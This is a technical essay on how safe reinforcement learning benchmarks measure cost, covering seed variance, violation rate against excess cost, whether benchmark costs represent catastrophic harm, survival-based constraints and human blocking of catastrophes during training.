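Two runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds produce different agents. A cost averaged over S seeds and N test episodes per seed therefore has two sources of error:

variance of the average = (variance between seeds)/S + (variance between episodes)/(S × N).

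Running more test episodes reduces only the error from variation between episodes, not the error from variation between training seeds. For example, suppose the true average costs of five seeds have a standard deviation of 6, and costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 23. The standard error of the overall average cost is then about 3 with 50 episodes per seed, and still about 2.7 with 5,000. The extra episodes give a more precise estimate for those five agents but reveal little about what a sixth training run would produce.

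Published plus-or-minus figures don't all refer to the same source of variation. In the zero-budget comparison, Wagner and colleagues describe theirs as standard deviations that show variation across five seeds. Some of the figures cannot be only that. CPO's cost on Car Circle is 0.98 ± 6.63, but five non-negative numbers with an average of 0.98 can have a standard deviation of at most 2.2, which occurs when four are zero and one is 4.9. The calculation must include more than five values, perhaps from several points late in training. (They smooth their training curves over 20 updates and may have done something similar here.)

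The interpretation of CPO's cost of 9.3 ± 8.0 on Point Goal depends on how the 8.0 was calculated. If it is the standard deviation of five averages over 50 episodes each, sampling noise would account for only 3 to 5 of the 8.0, and the agents probably differed in safety. If it is the standard deviation of averages over single batches of 20 episodes, noise would account for 5 to 7.5, and the agents may have been similarly safe. The safety probability of 0.86 ± 0.05 fits the second reading, because five identical agents tested for 50 episodes each would differ by about 0.05 by chance.

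Small differences in the zero-budget results are not reliable. With 250 episodes for each algorithm, the gap between CPO's safety probability of 0.86 and C-TRPO's 0.88 is smaller than its standard error of 0.03. The gap between CPO and SB-TRPO's 0.68 is far larger than sampling noise. The measured episodes also came from the end of training, when the policy was still changing, and 50 episodes at 20 per update would span about three versions of it.

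Kwon and colleagues show variation between test runs as bands of two standard errors in their charts, and they list results for each of three training seeds in a separate table. On their PointGoal task, A-Lag's average cost was 0.35 lower than Safe AD's. A-Lag's cost was lower by 0.12 and 1.79 with two of the seeds but higher by 0.87 with the third, so retraining could easily change which method has the lower cost.

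### When violation rate and excess cost disagree

Average cost also doesn't distinguish frequent violations from large ones. Kwon and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of episodes that exceed the budget, and the excess cost as the average amount above it, counting episodes within the budget as zero. Excess cost is the violation rate times the average overrun among episodes that exceed the budget. They drew the budget at random between 0 and 15 on their two speed-limit tasks.

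| Task and method | Violation rate | Average overrun | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.17 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.23 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 1.99 |

On Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often but by twice as much, so the two methods had nearly the same excess cost. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded the budget more often but had lower excess cost. Its average total cost was also lower, 3.59 against 3.70, so a table with only average costs would not have shown the more frequent violations.

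When the budget is zero, excess cost equals average cost, and it can still conflict with the violation rate, as it did in the comparison of P3O and SB-TRPO on Swimmer Velocity. On Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian and SB-TRPO had almost the same cost, 17 and 18, but their violation rates were 21% and 32%.

The violation rate is easier to measure than the average cost because it doesn't depend on how long each violation lasts. For CPO on Point Goal, the standard error of the violation rate over 50 episodes is about 35% of its value. The standard error of the average cost is also 35% of its value if all violations are equally long, but about 50% if their lengths vary as much as assumed earlier. Even so, it takes about 2,300 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1% and 2% at the 5% significance level.

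### What to publish for a tight budget

A paper that claims low cost at a tight budget should report the number of violating episodes and the number tested for each seed. Readers can calculate an upper bound on the violation rate from "0 of 50", but not from "0.00". The average cost of violating episodes and the cost of the worst one would show how serious the failures were. The paper should also report return, because a robot that doesn't move may incur no cost.

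Readers also need to know whether the policy was frozen during testing, whether its actions included random noise, how long episodes lasted and how the layouts were chosen. Testing all algorithms on the same layouts removes some of the random variation from comparisons, and Kwon and colleagues do this by giving each method the same tasks and budgets.

Papers should state whether each plus-or-minus figure is a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether it is calculated over episodes, seeds or both. With only five seeds, a 95% interval for the average extends about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2, and with three seeds it extends 4.3. When most of the values are zero, even these intervals can be misleading, and listing the result for each seed is more informative.

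## Whether benchmark costs represent catastrophic harm

Even a precise cost estimate measures only how often an agent triggers the events the benchmark's designers chose to count. Ray and colleagues motivate Safety Gym with much more serious events, such as robots injuring people and AI systems damaging a power grid. A low cost on these tasks is evidence that an agent would avoid such harm only to the extent that the cost signal resembles a catastrophe, meaning serious, irreversible harm.

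### An unsafe step compared with a catastrophe

| Property | Usual cost in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What follows | The episode usually continues, and the robot can still earn reward | The harm is permanent, and the task may be over |
| Duration | Each further unsafe step adds 1 | A single moment can be enough |
| Severity | All unsafe steps count the same | One event can be thousands of times worse than another |
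| Physical effect | None, for hazard circles | Injury, death or destroyed equipment |
| Warning | Lidar shows where the hazards are | The robot may have no sensor for the danger |
| Use in training | The agent learns from many violations | Even one example may be too many |

The last difference is the largest. A Point agent that trains for 10 million steps can take 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the usual budget on average.

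*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the share of unsafe training steps for five algorithms trained on PointGoal1 for 10 million steps. The share ranged from about 1% for CPO (roughly 100,000 steps) to 16% for WCSAC (1.6 million). If the first unsafe step had destroyed the robot, none of these agents would have learned the task.

Some suites grade severity, but only in simple ways. In HASARD's cave-descent task, the damage from a fall grows in proportion to its height above a harmless minimum, and ten falls that cost 10 each count the same as one that costs 100. In HASARD's Collateral Damage task, the cost is the number of neutral characters the agent kills, and each victim reappears immediately.

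Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a definition of safety because a rule against irreversible actions would also forbid good ones. A successful operation by a surgical robot, for example, is irreversible. This is a good reason not to penalise every irreversible action, but it does not justify giving a permanent injury the same cost as a scratch.

### When equal costs mean equal risk

Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. They also borrow from safety engineering the idea that making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. On this view, a step inside a circle is a moment when an accident could happen, like a second spent in the path of a forklift. It makes sense to count these steps even though they are not accidents themselves.

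This fits their claim that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal safety risk. They use the claim to defend counting all cost in training, not only the part above the budget. They don't derive the claim, but a simple model shows when it holds.

Suppose each unsafe step has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe. In an episode with C unsafe steps, the chance of a catastrophe is

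1 − (1 − q)^C ≤ qC.

If the expected cost is at most d, the chance of a catastrophe is therefore at most qd per episode. The table shows the model's results for two policies with an average cost of 25.

| Chance of catastrophe per unsafe step | 25 steps in every episode | 250 steps in one episode out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 10% |

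Equal costs mean equal risk when q is very small. When q is large, the policy with concentrated costs is much safer, because most of its unsafe steps come after a catastrophe would already have happened. A limit on the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes would rank the two policies in the opposite order, since that average is 250 for the policy with concentrated costs and 25 for the other.

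The claim is also hard to reconcile with Ray and colleagues' argument that safety requirements have a saturation point. If every unit of cost carries the same risk, cutting cost from 25 to zero removes as much risk as cutting it from 50 to 25. A budget of 25 can be a saturation point only if the remaining risk is already negligible. If a designer accepts one catastrophe in a million episodes, q, the chance of catastrophe per unit of cost, can be at most 1 in 25 million. The benchmarks don't specify q, so nobody can check whether a budget of 25 is strict enough.

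### The dispute over positive budgets

Wagner and colleagues accept positive budgets for what they call soft constraints, such as wear or energy use. A robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out can use some energy without harm. But they argue that if any cost represents a catastrophic failure, no amount of it is acceptable. Setting a positive budget then confuses the specification, which should describe what the designer wants, with a hyperparameter that researchers tune to make an algorithm work.

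Neither the usual cost budget of 25 nor the budgets that later researchers chose for each task were based on an acceptable level of harm.

But a positive budget doesn't have to be arbitrary. If a designer accepts one catastrophe in a million episodes and knows that q is 1 in 10,000, the bound above gives a budget of 0.01. If every unsafe step is a catastrophe, q is 1 and the budget is one in a million, which is practically zero. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a unit of cost represents. Wagner and colleagues treat it as an accident, while Ray and colleagues' argument works best if it represents exposure to a possible accident.

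A zero budget allows no violations, but the circles still have no physical effect and the agent still learns by entering them. At the end of training with a zero budget, CPO's agents violated the constraint in 14% of Point Goal episodes. Even at that rate throughout training, each agent would have violated the constraint in 2,800 of its 20,000 training episodes.

Wagner and colleagues say they are concerned with the final policy, and they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting that contains the damage. This assumption is reasonable for a warehouse robot with a good simulator. It doesn't cover the case that worried Ray and colleagues, who expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world because interactions with people are hard to simulate.

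A zero budget can also be impossible to meet. Tomilin and colleagues consider perfect safety unattainable for a self-driving car, which has imperfect sensors and must share the road with unpredictable pedestrians. They contrast this with controlling a nuclear reactor, which they say leaves no margin for error. Under a zero budget, the car would have to stay parked, and even that might not be enough, because another driver could hit it.

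SB-TRPO's convergence guarantee doesn't help here, because the lowest-cost policy may be to leave the car parked. A designer who wants the car to drive has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that SB-TRPO does not directly support an arbitrary positive cost limit.

### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

Other researchers have changed the measure instead of the budget. Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation is more harmful than several brief ones with the same total cost. Their measure starts with the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode. For a batch of episodes, the maximum consecutive cost is

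MCC = max over episodes of (longest unsafe run / episode length).

The expected maximum consecutive cost (EMCC) is the longest run of consecutive steps that incur a cost, as a fraction of episode length, averaged over the batches in a period of training. A robot that spends 12 steps in a row inside a hazard during a 1,000-step episode scores 0.012. A robot that touches hazards 12 separate times for one step each scores 0.001, although both have a total cost of 12.

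Eckel and colleagues trained three agents per algorithm with a cost limit of 25. The EMCC figures below average only the worst 10% of batches from the last third of training.

| Task and algorithm | Unsafe share of training steps | EMCC | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 17% | 0.58 | 19.78 | 74.73 |
| PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian | 33% | 0.21 | 57.54 | 182.4 |
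| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 0.39 | −1.57 | 27.07 |
| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 6% | 0.10 | 25.73 | 57.07 |

On PointGoal1, the two algorithms spent similar shares of training in violation. But TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC of 0.39 corresponds to about 390 unsafe steps in a row, which suggests that the robot was stuck in a hazard in the worst episodes. The algorithm's final return was negative, which fits the earlier finding that unproductive agents can still have very long violations.

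However, some of the gap between the algorithms would appear even if they behaved identically, because MCC takes the worst episode in each batch and their batches differed in size. TRPO-Lagrangian's batches had 10 episodes on PointGoal1 and 20 on PointCircle1, while SAC-Lagrangian's had one. On PointGoal1, the worst 10% of batches therefore reflect roughly the worst 1% of TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes but the worst 10% of SAC-Lagrangian's.

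An agent can also score well on EMCC while steadily violating the constraint. Eckel and colleagues built a small task, Circle2D, in which the agent tries to get close to a point inside a forbidden region. On level 2, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the region. It spent about 9 of the 50 steps in each episode there, above the limit of 5, but had an EMCC of only 0.18. SAC-LB, which replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a smooth barrier function, had a final cost of zero but an EMCC of 0.57 late in training. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which shows that TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit.

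Whether long runs of unsafe steps are worse depends on the type of harm. A motor that overheats after a minute can survive many short overloads but not a long one. If the danger is striking a person, a single unsafe step is enough to cause harm, and that collision would have an MCC of only 0.001. In the model with a constant risk per step, it makes no difference whether the unsafe steps are consecutive.

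### Treating violations as a threat to survival

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build a similar model of risk into the objective itself. In their experiments, a step with cost c has a survival probability of

α = e^(−λc),

where λ now sets how dangerous a unit of cost is. The algorithm multiplies the reward for that step, and all later reward, by α. With λ = 0.2, one unsafe step reduces the value of everything that follows to 82%, and a 12-step hazard crossing reduces it to 9%. The simulated robot doesn't actually break, but the agent learns as if it might have.

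Instead of setting a cost budget, the designer requires the agent to survive until a randomly drawn time T with probability at least ρ. The chance that T equals t is (1 − γ)γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, so early times are the most likely. The constraint is therefore weak against late failures. With γ = 0.99, a robot that always fails at step 500 still survives until T with a probability of 99.3%. Milosevic and colleagues state that the method discourages dangerous actions without prohibiting them and gives no hard safety guarantee.

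They also relate survival to the usual constraint. If G is the total cost up to time T, the expected discounted cost is E[G], while the survival probability is E[e^(−λG)]. Neither determines the other in general. Additional cost barely lowers the survival probability once it is near zero, so two policies can have the same survival probability and very different expected costs.

The two constraints match if the chance that G is at least b falls off as e^(−b/τ) for some constant τ. The expected cost is then τ, and the survival probability is 1/(1 + λτ). If each unsafe step had an 18% chance of destroying the robot (λ = 0.2), a budget of 25 would require a survival probability of only one in six.

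The match fails for agents that are usually safe, because the formula implies that practically every run has some cost. If only a share p of runs have any cost, and cost in those runs follows the exponential pattern, the expected cost is pτ and the survival probability is 1 − pλτ/(1 + λτ). With p = 0.14 and τ = 66, roughly CPO's figures on Point Goal, the expected cost is 9.2 and survival is 87% at λ = 0.2. If the same expected cost followed the exponential pattern across all runs, survival would be only 35%.

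Milosevic and colleagues checked the pattern on Safety-Gymnasium using agents trained without constraints. HalfCheetah roughly fitted it. On CarButton the curve had an exponential shape but started at the wrong height, so it did not match. When they trained their AS-SAC algorithm there with various fixed values of λ, it either exceeded the cost limit of 25 or lost its reward. On PointGoal, neither of their two algorithms met the limit after 1 million steps, but after 3 million AS-SAC had a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4.

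Failing to meet a cost budget on CarButton shows that an agent trained for survival may do badly on a test that adds up costs, not that survival is the wrong goal. An agent trained to limit total cost could likewise do badly on a test of survival. Survival is arguably the better criterion for catastrophes, but λ has to be set from knowledge of the real danger, which the benchmark doesn't provide.

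Sauté reinforcement learning, the method behind HASARD's PPOSauté baseline, shows the agent its unspent budget to try to keep every episode within budget, not just the average. A budget of 25 would exclude a policy that takes 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten, but allow one that takes 25 in every episode. If each unsafe step had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, an episode under the allowed policy would be about nine times as likely to end in one. At a budget of zero, the unspent budget starts at zero and changes only after a violation, so it gives the agent no advance warning.

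### Ending the episode at the first violation

HASARD has a hard-constraint setting in which a violation has immediate consequences. In some tasks the episode ends at the first unsafe step,

T = min{t : cost at step t > 0},

and the agent incurs a large cost. Touching lava in Volcanic Venture, for instance, is fatal. In Armament Burden, where the agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone, exceeding its carrying capacity makes it drop everything.

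In this setting, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, which ignores cost, and PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero. The table compares level 1 returns with those of PPO-Lagrangian under the default rules and budgets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, default | PPO-Lagrangian, hard | PPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.51 | 0.01 | 13.97 |
| Volcanic Venture | 42.40 | 1.15 | 15.47 |
| Remedy Rush | 36.37 | 0.01 | 18.09 |
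| Collateral Damage | 29.09 | 0.15 | 10.12 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 21.49 | 0.03 | 3.73 |
| Precipice Plunge | 147.24 | 194.4 | 38.40 |

PPO-Lagrangian lost almost all its return on five of the six tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to penalties harsh enough to deter exploration. However, the hard setting changes the budget, the size of the penalty and the consequences of a violation at once. The multiplier cannot fall when the budget is zero, and this might have made the agents inactive even if their episodes had continued after a violation.

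Precipice Plunge, the cave-descent task, is the exception. PPO jumped off the first ledge, earned a little reward and died. PPO-Lagrangian learned to climb down and earned more than it had under the looser default budget, which suggests that its default training missed a better policy. Tomilin and colleagues say it reached the bottom without falling, but its average cost was 0.65. PPO's cost was exactly 10.00, so if each fatal fall costs 10, about 6.5% of PPO-Lagrangian's episodes still ended in one.

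In Armament Burden, PPO learned to leave the heavier weapons behind without a cost signal, because exceeding the limit destroyed the reward it was about to collect. This loss is closer to a real catastrophe than a cost that is only counted separately, but the agent still had to lose its load repeatedly before it learned.

Ending episodes at a violation can also encourage violations, because an agent that expects negative reward from the remaining steps improves its return by ending the episode early. Milosevic and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative, and they add a positive constant to the rewards in Safety-Gymnasium.

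Short episodes can also make an agent look safer. Early in training on Hopper Velocity, where an episode ends when the robot falls, Eckel and colleagues found a lower cost per episode for TRPO-Lagrangian than for SAC-LB. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter, so it had fewer steps in which to break the speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's longest violations took up a larger share of each episode, with an EMCC of 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

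### Blocking catastrophes during training

In all these formulations, the agent learns from violations after they happen. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, instead tried to train agents on Atari games without a single catastrophe. A person watched the agent play and blocked any action that would have caused one. After about four hours, a classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions took over.

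The researchers chose which events counted as catastrophes, such as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. When catastrophes were this easy to recognise, the system prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. An agent that received only penalties kept causing catastrophes because it forgot how to avoid them. This is a serious weakness in learning from penalties alone, since an agent receives fewer penalties to learn from as it gets better at avoiding an event.

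The system did worse on Road Runner, where the catastrophes were harder to recognise. It reduced their number but did not eliminate them, and the agent found situations that the classifier misclassified. An agent that keeps searching for reward will tend to find such errors if the forbidden actions yield high reward.

Saunders and colleagues also concluded that the approach would need too much human labour in more complex environments. A classifier needs examples of dangerous actions, and these may be rare. If it needs 1,000 examples and the agent attempts a dangerous action once in 100,000 steps, a person must watch 100 million steps. At one step per second, that takes more than three years without a break.

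Blocking also has to come early enough. A person can cancel a single button press in an Atari game, but a heavy robot moving at speed may need many steps to stop. The events in these games were no more harmful than driving through a circle in Safety Gym. The experiment's advantage is that its standard of success counts every catastrophe from the first step of training.

### What a good score is evidence for

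A bad score on these benchmarks is more informative than a good one. If an agent has trained for thousands of episodes and still enters stationary hazards that it can sense, there is little reason to trust it around people. A good score shows that an agent can learn to avoid events that it can detect and has already caused many times, on layouts like those it trained on.

A low cost on a benchmark doesn't show that the cost function covers the harms that matter. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move this problem, because a designer can leave something out of a cost function as easily as out of a reward. They reply that agents could learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over from one task to another. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture, and their benchmark can't test it because the benchmark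 supplies the correct cost at every step.

Nor does a low cost in simulation justify removing other protections. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining even SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate after deployment.
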